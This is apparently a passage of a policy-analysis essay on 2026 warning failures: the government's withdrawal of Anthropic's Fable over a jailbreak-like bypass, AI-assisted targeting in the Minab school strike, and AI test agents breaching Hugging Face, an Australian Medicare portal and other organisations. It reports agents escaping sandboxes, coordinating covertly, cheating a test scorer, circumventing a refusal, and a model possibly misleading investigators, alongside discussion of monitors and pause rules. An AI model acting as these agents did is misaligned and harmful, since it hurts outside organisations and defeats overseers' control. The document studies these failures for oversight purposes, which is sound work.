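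Amazon gave the government its report that evening. By Friday morning at least five other companies had contacted senior officials, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, called a meeting at the White House. Officials then phoned Anthropic. Dario Amodei joined three calls, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays a Politico report. According to a repost of that report, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), officials urged Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with them on the flaw. He asked for more time and information but didn't commit to withdrawing it, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

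The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without government approval. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even when that person is in the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. This was the complete withdrawal that officials had been asking for all afternoon. Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

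On Saturday David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, published the administration's version of events. The same day, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a second motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. On Monday dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The two sides kept meeting, and on 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July.

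### Where the accounts conflict

| Question | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| How long did Anthropic have? | Officials spent hours asking it to cooperate (White House official, Hindustan Times) | 90 minutes, with no request to cooperate (person familiar with the company's position, Hindustan Times) |
| Did Anthropic see the evidence? | Officials told it about the bypass, and it dismissed the problem (Sacks, reported by Albergotti) | The government gave it only verbal evidence (Anthropic) |
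| Did Amazon volunteer the finding? | Jassy raised it on a call about something else (Nolan) | Amazon was answering a request for feedback (Hindustan Times) |
| Was there a link to China? | A suspected intrusion was part of the reason (one unnamed source, Albergotti) | Officials never raised it in the talks (Anthropic spokesperson, Albergotti) |
| Did government experts check the finding? | The National Security Agency reviewed it (White House official, Hindustan Times) | The analysis needs re-examining (open letter) |

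Some of these conflicts are smaller than they look. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the 90 minutes began with a call at 1 p.m., which would put the deadline at 2:30, almost three hours before the order came. The Decoder counts the 90 minutes from the order, in which case Anthropic overran them, since the model stayed up until about 10 p.m. Either way, the company had more than four hours between the first demand and the order. The parties still disagree about what happened in those hours. Officials say they pleaded with the company, while its side says it was given only a deadline, with no details of the threat.

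The two sides even disagree about whether Amodei was available. Officials say Anthropic told them he was at a wellness retreat, which the company calls absolutely false. One person close to Anthropic says Amodei joined the talks within 75 minutes of the first contact and that the company offered other executives in the meantime. His availability has no bearing on how dangerous the model was, but it may have affected the decision, since officials told Fox Business that their dealings with the company had destroyed their trust in it.

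Anthropic complained that the evidence was only verbal, but in the same statement it said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed lay behind the order. Amazon had also told it about the bypass directly. Anthropic therefore knew the technical finding but had to guess at the government's reasoning. If officials had a second worry, such as China, the company could not answer it.

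Both accounts of Amazon's role could be true, because Jassy might have mentioned the finding unprompted and then been asked for the report. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks. Whether Amazon or the government raised the matter first affects how much weight the other warnings deserve, because officials who ask several companies for concerns about a new model will probably hear some whatever the model is like. The other five companies' warnings also add little if they were repeating what Amazon had found. Fox Business reports that all six companies found a workaround while testing the model, but The Decoder says only that the others raised concerns. Six independent discoveries would be much stronger evidence of a weak safeguard than one discovery that six executives had heard about.

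The suspicion about China concerns Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, and no source claims that the group used Amazon's technique or got into Fable. Someone with access to Mythos would have little need to bypass Fable's safeguards. Albergotti could not establish which organisation was involved, how it got in or how the White House had found out. If the suspicion was correct, it was a reason to restrict Mythos and improve its security, but at best a weak reason to withdraw Fable.

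If the White House official's account is accurate, officials consulted technical experts at the NSA, who looked at Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had "proof". Officials had less than a day for this because Amazon handed over its report on Thursday evening. No source says they asked CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing institute, before the order. CAISI would have been an obvious choice because the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

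### Proof of what?

Anthropic had repeatedly said that its Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the general public, and it relied on Fable's safeguards when selling it. Officials then learned of a flaw in those safeguards, and the company would not take the model down while they investigated. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks argued that any bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. Someone who believed there was even a small chance of attacks on banks could reasonably have accepted losing one product for a few weeks.

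Sacks also accused Amodei of refusing to fix the flaw, but the other accounts don't fully support this. In Politico's version, Amodei asked for time and made no commitment to withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. A developer can decline to withdraw a model and still be willing to repair it. Officials may have taken a refusal to withdraw the model as a refusal to fix it, or they may have thought that fixing it while it was still on sale would take too long.

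The officials' case is weakest where it infers danger from the bypass. Both sides agree that the technique got Fable to do something its safeguards should have blocked, but they disagree about whether it reached the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. Fox Business reports that it opened the model's full cyber abilities, whereas Anthropic said on the evening of the order that it exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. An NSA finding that the bypass worked would not settle this disagreement. The threshold rule depends on the loss that withdrawing Fable would avoid. If an attacker could get the same help from a model that stayed on sale, that loss is close to zero, and the order was unjustified no matter how sure officials were about the bypass.

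Anthropic later tested this directly. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable did in the examples in Amazon's report. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. This is good evidence that the examples needed no special ability. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because testing a bypass on easy problems doesn't show what it would unlock on hard ones. That would take a trial on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to that model, but its account doesn't describe such a trial.

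Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She said publicly that it described a technique defenders use, not a jailbreak, and that the order was a self-inflicted setback for national security. Her opinion is the most useful outside one because she had read the report, although Anthropic chose her to read it.

The open letter is evidence that experts thought the order was doing a lot of harm, which raises the C in the threshold rule, but it gives an official little information about how dangerous the bypass was. Moussouris writes that the signatories would stake their reputations on the view that "whatever the paper says", it doesn't justify depriving defenders of the models, though many of them had presumably not read the paper.

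Anthropic also warned that withdrawing models over narrow bypasses would halt nearly all new releases in the industry, since every safeguard in use has such gaps. That argument is convincing against a rule that covers every model, but Sacks's standard applied only to models that could serve as cyberweapons. Even so, if perfect resistance to jailbreaks is impossible, as Anthropic believes, no developer could sell a powerful cyber model under his standard.

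Other critics doubted that security was the real reason. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, said that the administration had been willing to weaken other export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic. CEPA, a policy institute, sees a pattern of pressure rising each time the company declines a request. Sacks denied any link. A fair test would be whether officials treated a comparable finding about another company's model the same way. The Information reported that officials were unlikely to extend the restriction to other developers, although Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 could already do the same work with no bypass. This is some evidence against the official explanation, but officials had not accepted that the models were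 equivalent.

Officials could have checked the argument about other models that Anthropic made on Friday's calls, according to Fortune (2026). They had good reason not to take the company's word for it. But Anthropic had confirmed by that evening that GPT-5.5 matched the report, so the comparison takes only hours, and a government laboratory could have run it over the weekend. By Jervis's distinction, a mistaken order would have been excusable if officials had no way to find the answer, but it is harder to excuse when a quick test would have shown whether the danger was new.

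### Why the government reversed itself

The government has not said it was wrong in June. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Diversion is the export-control term for technology reaching people who should not have it. The word "now" implies that the risks had changed since the order, not that officials had misjudged them.

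As part of the change, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic says the remaining cases yield too little detail to help an attacker. If 1 per cent of attempts got through independently, someone would need about 70 tries for an even chance of at least one success. The classifier is a real obstacle to this technique, but its success rate against unreported techniques is unknown. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did think that of the old safeguards, their judgement supports the company's view of the original order, but CAISI's own words would be better evidence than a paraphrase by the company it tested.

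New evidence seems to have mattered less. The comparison with weaker models was a reason to lift the order at once, without retraining anything, and Anthropic had made that argument from the first day, but officials waited for the classifier and for promises. DW reports that Lutnick, in a letter Reuters saw, wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks and to cooperate with the government. The company offered officials earlier access to future models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Most of this concerns later models and did nothing to make Fable safer in June.

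The government's treatment of Mythos 5 is the clearest sign that negotiation was important. The new classifier was for Fable, and Anthropic describes no change to Mythos 5, yet the government allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again four days before it released Fable. CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement after weeks of talks, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls it a fragile truce. The most likely explanation is a settlement in which officials got a repair and a more cooperative company, Anthropic got its products back, and neither side had to concede the argument.

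The shutdown still affects users because the new classifier refuses more requests. Moussouris complained after the return that overactive safeguards stop defenders from finding bugs that attackers will find anyway. If the order was a false alarm, some of the harm it caused has continued after it ended. The dispute also led Anthropic and its partners to start drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity.

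The episode fits both sides of the argument about evidence-based policy. The government heard of the bypass by chance, because an executive had a call scheduled on another subject, as Casper and colleagues would expect. Officials then withdrew the measure after only 18 days, which fits Bommasani and colleagues' expectation that it wouldn't last. A rule requiring developers to report serious bypasses might have met both concerns, since CAISI could then have had the finding before anyone called the White House.

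### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab during classes. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong, relying on officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

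Counts of the dead vary. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150, including at least 123 children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) says the news site Drop Site, which interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers, counted at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites Iranian state media's count of 182, made up of 168 children and 14 teachers. In late November The Atlantic counted more than 170 civilians dead, according to an Arabic summary on the site Lebanon24. The highest figure comes from a party to the war, but even by the lowest count, this was the American military's deadliest targeting error of the century for children.

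The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard navy compound. Satellite pictures from 2013 show a single site. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the compound and the school had its own entrance, The New Arab reports. The Los Angeles Times describes a 2018 picture showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The American target database still recorded the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility when planners drew up the list for the first day of the war.

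In 2019 an intelligence analyst recorded the changes in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual corrections. Its automated replacement is years late, and congressional auditors criticised the system in 2020. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody updated its entry.

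The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the wall, the entrance and the playground were all in place. If the date is right, the pictures that planners used should already have shown a school, so their age alone doesn't explain the mistake. A person who examined them without relying on the label might have recognised the school.

Wohlstetter's explanation of Pearl Harbor, in which noise hides the signals, fits Minab only in part. Consistent with her account, someone in the organisation had the crucial clue years in advance. But the analyst's note never reached the planners, so they could not have found it by sorting through messages more carefully. They needed a link between two computer systems, or a person responsible for carrying corrections from one to the other. The number of other corrections still sitting in unconnected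 tools matters more for future strikes than what happened to this one note, but nobody outside the Pentagon knows that number.

### Warnings and missing reviewers

Three sources told CNN that officials had repeatedly received warnings to re-verify old intelligence and had ignored them for the sake of "expediency". The target-development software contained these alerts, according to The New Arab's account of the report. The Los Angeles Times' sources instead say that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too much on their software, expecting it to flag stale information.

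Both descriptions could be accurate if they refer to different systems or different people, but the remedies differ. If the software gave no warning, better software might prevent the next mistake. If officials saw warnings and went ahead anyway, more warnings would probably change little, and someone would need the power to stop a strike until a person had dealt with the warnings. The Pentagon's report should be able to settle this, since software usually keeps a record of the alerts it displays.

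Officials had less time than usual. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Target vetting, a formal check on the quality of the intelligence behind a target, is optional under American doctrine. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether the command used this check. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's work on military AI, said a command had no excuse for not verifying its intelligence.

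There were also fewer people to check targets. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. That team did not review the Minab site, partly because commanders had not involved it in planning. If a reviewer needed half an hour per target, one person would take 500 hours, or about 12 working weeks, to review a list of 1,000, while ten people would take just over a week. It is uncertain whether a reviewer would have spotted the school, but one person could have reviewed only a small part of the list.

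Speed was valuable for some of the targets. A missile launcher that can fire back within the hour is worth hitting first. It is less clear that a fixed building had to be on the same day's list before anyone had looked at a recent picture of it. The strike could not be undone, and postponing it would have kept the option of hitting the building later.

### What part AI played

Nobody has shown that AI chose this target. People had classified the site as military years before the war, and the error was in the database before any AI system used it.

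Central Command used AI in the campaign through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data and helps commanders choose and track targets. People involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that staff put the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and that it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. The software may have ranked the site highly, or planners may have already put the Revolutionary Guard's navy near the top of their list and used the software only to organise their choices. According to earlier reports relayed by The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but none of the accounts connects Claude's suggestions to the school.

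Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This may be true under its contracts, but people familiar with them acknowledged that users often come to expect more of such tools than the terms promise. After the strike, Palantir built a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has already found some. The company evidently could have offered this check earlier, but the customer may not have asked for it.

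The stronger argument against the use of AI is that it reduces the time and attention people give to each target. Preparing lists of proposed targets used to take staff hours, and with Maven much of that work took minutes. A planner working slowly through a file may notice something odd. That chance is lost when software does the work, unless someone uses the time saved to check the data, and the Pentagon was cutting the staff who might have done so. The remaining reviewers will also look less carefully if they trust automated output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. On this argument, AI contributed to the strike even though it did not select the school. However, people had already missed the same false label in several reviews.

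### An inquiry without a published report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the Iran school strike, according to the Los Angeles Times, and a full inquiry began in March. Officials said in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. In October, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, cited unnamed sources who said that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was still going on. Lawmakers in both houses of Congress put provisions into draft defence bills to force the report's release. In late November, after the elections, The Atlantic reported that the findings were still unpublished.

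What the public knows about the inquiry therefore comes from anonymous officials who chose what to share. They blame old data, haste, staff cuts and too much trust in software. These causes are plausible, but outsiders can't judge how much each contributed. Officials would have reason to stress the staff cuts if they had opposed Hegseth on them, or the software if they had approved the target list.

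The only independent finding came in September, when a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission said that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure went beyond negligence. Its report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first suggested that Iran had carried out the strike, then said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

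### A fresh report and an old label

Fable's withdrawal may have been a false alarm. Minab was a miss if the danger is a wrong entry on a target list, because nobody acted on the signs that this entry was wrong. It was also a false alarm about the building, because the planners attacked a military threat that was no longer there. Whether a mistake counts as a miss or a false alarm depends on which danger one has in mind, and a system built to detect hidden enemies can be poor at recognizing schools mistaken for military sites.

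The amount of attention did not match the quality of the information in either case. Amazon's report was new, came from a famous chief executive and concerned a product in the news, so it reached the highest levels of the White House within a day. The entry for Minab had been out of date for almost a decade, but no event drew attention to it. To catch outdated entries, someone has to look for them, or the system has to remove a target automatically when nobody has checked it for a set time.

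The Minab strike warranted more checking than the Fable order because a missile strike cannot be undone, while officials could lift the order and later did. Yet the order followed three calls with the company and reportedly a review by the NSA, while the strike went ahead despite repeated warnings to look again, if CNN's sources are right. In both cases, a quick check could have addressed the point in doubt. Officials could have run Amazon's examples on another model, and planners could have looked at a recent satellite picture.

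Anthropic could also contest the government's decision. It published its objections the same evening, tested rival models, sent engineers to Washington and had dozens of experts campaigning for it, so a well-funded opponent had an interest in finding any mistake in the government's reasoning. The teachers and parents in Minab didn't know that their school was on a list. When the people a decision will harm can't contest it, the only objections come from inside the organisation, and Central Command had one person left whose job was to raise them.

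## Incident investigations: how late warnings reached those who needed them

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. In 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were testing broke into the systems of at least eight outside organisations. None of the companies intended this. Investigators have since worked out, in most cases, how long the warning took to reach the people affected.

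| Incident | When it happened | Developer found out | Affected party heard from developer | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, connection made on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation still not reached by 30 July | 30 July |
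| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | September |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is the only victim that clearly noticed its break-in without help. It contained the attack and went to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance, Medicare, learned of its break-in from OpenAI. Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the two organisations Anthropic reached had not detected anything either.

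Anthropic had held evidence of the break-ins by its models since April, but it began checking its test records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. It found all three break-ins within a day of spotting suspicious transcripts. O'Neill and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, report that the company admitted it could have done more to review its logs and transcripts. OpenAI similarly found the Medicare break-in in a review of old runs that it started after the July attack.

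One disclosure therefore led to four other discoveries. A developer that delays its own disclosure may also delay discoveries by others. Google might be an example, because it confirmed the May break-ins only in September, after a press enquiry. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* ("OpenAI's AI agent hacked an Australian government site"), on the Ukrainian site bzh.life, describes those break-ins as the first known case of their kind, although Anthropic's earliest was in April. If Google knew by June and had said so, OpenAI and Anthropic could have searched their records before the July attack, but if it found out later, the delay did less damage.

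These delays probably understate the problem, because they cover only the break-ins that someone has found.

### The signals before the Hugging Face attack

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability, and intended the agents to work alone without open internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unofficial message board and about 700 joined the attack. They were mostly looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had already got their answers by cheating, but expected the scorer to check how they had done so. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

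OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble before July. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Late on 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the internal service that hosted the board. Responders investigated the next day and found that an intruder had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the security hole. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had set up a new board. The break-in at Hugging Face began three days later.

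According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the board or what the communication between agents meant. Yet the team in May and the responders in June had each seen a board. As with the analyst's note about the school in Minab, people in the organisation had the crucial fact, but it did not reach the people deciding what to do.

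The decision of 27 June was a different kind of failure, because the people who understood the alert advised carrying on. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. ExploitGym's tasks require models to hack, so signs of hacking may have looked like the test working as intended. That would fit Jervis's argument that people see in the evidence what they expect to see.

In July, responders treated the outage mainly as a security fault. They fixed the vulnerability and reported it to the software's maker, which is good practice against an ordinary intruder but was not enough against agents that kept looking for other ways out. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident and may take several specialist teams to handle.

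The test results also contained a clue. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents with an impossible task had more reason to look for a way to cheat. Before the attack, though, few people would have seen an unsolvable task as a security risk rather than a flaw in the test.

Betts argued that decision-makers cause most intelligence failures, but in OpenAI's account the leaders lacked information and the on-call staff made the doubtful judgement. A company reporting on itself may be inclined to attribute the failure to staff rather than leaders. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its processes shaped the response.

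The discovery involved some luck. On 17 July, four days after the attack ended, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had exposed OpenAI's data. The alert of 19 July came from a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Investigators connected the two incidents on 20 July, when OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. They might have taken longer if the agents had not also broken into OpenAI's systems, although Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

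### A rule that makes staff justify carrying on

OpenAI has since changed how it handles ambiguous alerts. Its monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning and actions, is supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff would now need a positive reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they let one continue because they saw no need to stop it.

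This applies the logic of precautionary activation to a single experiment, and how much disruption it causes depends on the number of false alarms. As a rough guide, six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review involved a break-in. A monitor that caught all six and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the others would raise about 147 alarms, of which 141 would be false. Pausing all 147 runs could still be worthwhile, since a paused experiment does much less harm than an attack on another company. But responders who have cleared dozens of false alarms may clear a real one too quickly.

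OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That result is encouraging, but it comes from testing the system on the incident the company has studied most closely. Judging the system also requires knowing how many harmless runs it flags and whether it catches behaviour unlike the agents' in July.

### What the outside investigators could examine

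Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credit for the analysis.

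The independent researchers' findings cover the agents' behaviour but little of OpenAI's. OpenAI set the period under investigation at 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of what staff saw in May and June and why the tests continued.

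The evidence about the agents has weaknesses too. Wijk and colleagues had far too much text for the three of them to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they mark in the text. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their editorial choices.

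A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* commented that OpenAI's terms were too restrictive for it to take credit for an independent investigation. The reader wants investigators to have, by law if necessary, the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. METR itself has proposed a broader inquiry that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause. It accepts that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

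Legal inquiries may yet uncover documents that show what the on-call staff were thinking on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

### Ninety-eight days in the Medicare case

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces the delays in the Medicare case day by day, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI had recorded the break-in internally by 12 August, 55 days later, but took another 29 days to tell Services Australia. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after that, and the public five days later.

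ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts". The company later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It makes sense to check before making an accusation that would be hard to take back, but a private message marked as unconfirmed would have put very little burden on either side. The portal stayed online with the same flaw while OpenAI checked.

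The company also chose a poor channel. It emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, and staff saw it on Friday afternoon. They began testing the claim on Monday. On Tuesday they confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. A phone call to the directorate in August might have produced the same result within days.

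Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact. That was reasonable for the damage done, since OpenAI's review found that the agent had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names but no patient records, but it was a poor basis for deciding who needed to know. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nothing until 19 September, after a minister's representative asked whether anyone had involved it. Services Australia's security chief replied that the initial effort had gone into verifying and fixing the problem. Like OpenAI's responders in July, his team had dealt with the incident as a software vulnerability, although the more unusual fact was that an agent had met a refusal and found a way around it.

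The affected party can also have reasons to keep an incident quiet. On 18 September the same official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the break-in without mutual agreement, while ministerial staff worried that the company might announce it first. News reports that day mentioned a new OpenAI timetable for disclosing incidents, which allowed six business days for incidents that were ready to disclose and twelve for those that needed a minor investigation. If OpenAI had applied the longer limit from 12 August, the public would have known about the break-in by 28 August, 13 days before the agency received its email.

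### The Tumbler Ridge account

A warning can also reach the people in charge, who then decide not to pass it on. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended contacting the Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026), but the company's leadership decided against it. OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people and injured 27 in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge.

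OpenAI confirmed to 1130 NewsRadio that it had considered a referral but found that the activity did not meet its threshold (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*). Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's critical account, quotes that threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The internal disagreement is less certain because the account of it comes from The Wall Street Journal's reporting. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026), which relays the same reporting, describes a dozen staff who debated the matter and decided not to alert the authorities, but it does not distinguish them from the leadership. The police have confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*,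 2026).

Edelson quotes the company's argument for a high bar, which was that referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turned up unannounced. A lower bar would also lead to reports about people who write violent fiction or confide dark thoughts, and some who need help might stop talking about it.

The threshold rule shows how large such harm would have to be to justify a high threshold for referral. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack does as much harm as 10,000 needless police visits and that a referral prevents half of the attacks it concerns. A referral is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 5,000, even though nearly every visit would be to someone harmless. If each visit did ten times as much harm, the threshold would rise to 1 in 500. Both thresholds are far below what most people would call a credible and imminent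 risk.

"Imminent" also concerns timing, which matters mainly because a distant danger leaves time to learn more. OpenAI gave up its best source of further information when it banned the account. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which the company did not find until the police had named the suspect. A referral would have given the warning to people who had other ways of investigating, though nobody can show that it would have prevented the shooting eight months later.

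eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that OpenAI wrote to the Canadian government in February that it would lower its referral threshold, detect banned users who return and set up direct contacts with the police. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* quotes a letter from Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, saying that the company "would refer the account banned in June 2025" if it found it today. Only the outcome is new, since the conversations are the same as they were in 2025. This change fits the prediction drawn from Betts about how organisations behave after a conspicuous miss.

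The new threshold may still be better than the old one. The company changed it with the Tumbler Ridge account in mind, so it will catch that account. The useful test is how many other people the company reports to the police under the new threshold, and how many of them were dangerous. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has called for a national threshold for AI companies. A government, rather than the company, would then decide how to balance missed threats against needless police visits, and it answers both to the people those threats endanger and to the people the police visit.

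### Judging decisions by their outcome

Readers of these accounts know how they ended, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. One of the three outside investigators published a personal essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If someone who studies such dangers for a living was surprised, it is unfair to expect an on-call engineer to have predicted the attack on 27 June.

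That excuses the failure to foresee an attack on another company, but not everything before it. In late May, agents had already broken an explicit limit by reaching the internet. OpenAI's staff did not need to know what would happen in July to decide that someone senior should hear about that breach.

Investigators are good at establishing the order of events. Without OpenAI's report, outsiders would not know that an alert had come two weeks before the attack, and without the Australian documents they could not distinguish the company's delay from the government's. But because investigators work backwards from a disaster, they seldom count similar false alarms. Letting the run continue looks careless if OpenAI's responders dealt with two such alerts in June, but much more ordinary if they dealt with 500 and the other 499 were harmless, though a stricter rule might still have been justified.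 The Tumbler Ridge decision is just as hard to judge without knowing how many similar accounts staff reviewed that year.

Anthropic's review comes closest to supplying such a number because it covered all the runs in which its models might have reached the internet. But its figure, six in 141,006, is the rate of break-ins, and a responder needs to know how often a worrying transcript turns out to be harmless.

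A company could obtain that rate from its own records. It could mix the alert of 27 June with others from the same weeks, remove all information about what happened afterwards, and ask experienced responders from elsewhere which runs they would have stopped. If most would have let the ExploitGym run continue, the fault probably lies in the rules or in the information in the alert. If they would have stopped it and few others, the original judgement was poor. If they would have stopped nearly everything, the company learns how many runs a more cautious rule would interrupt.

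## Written safety policies: how commitments changed under pressure

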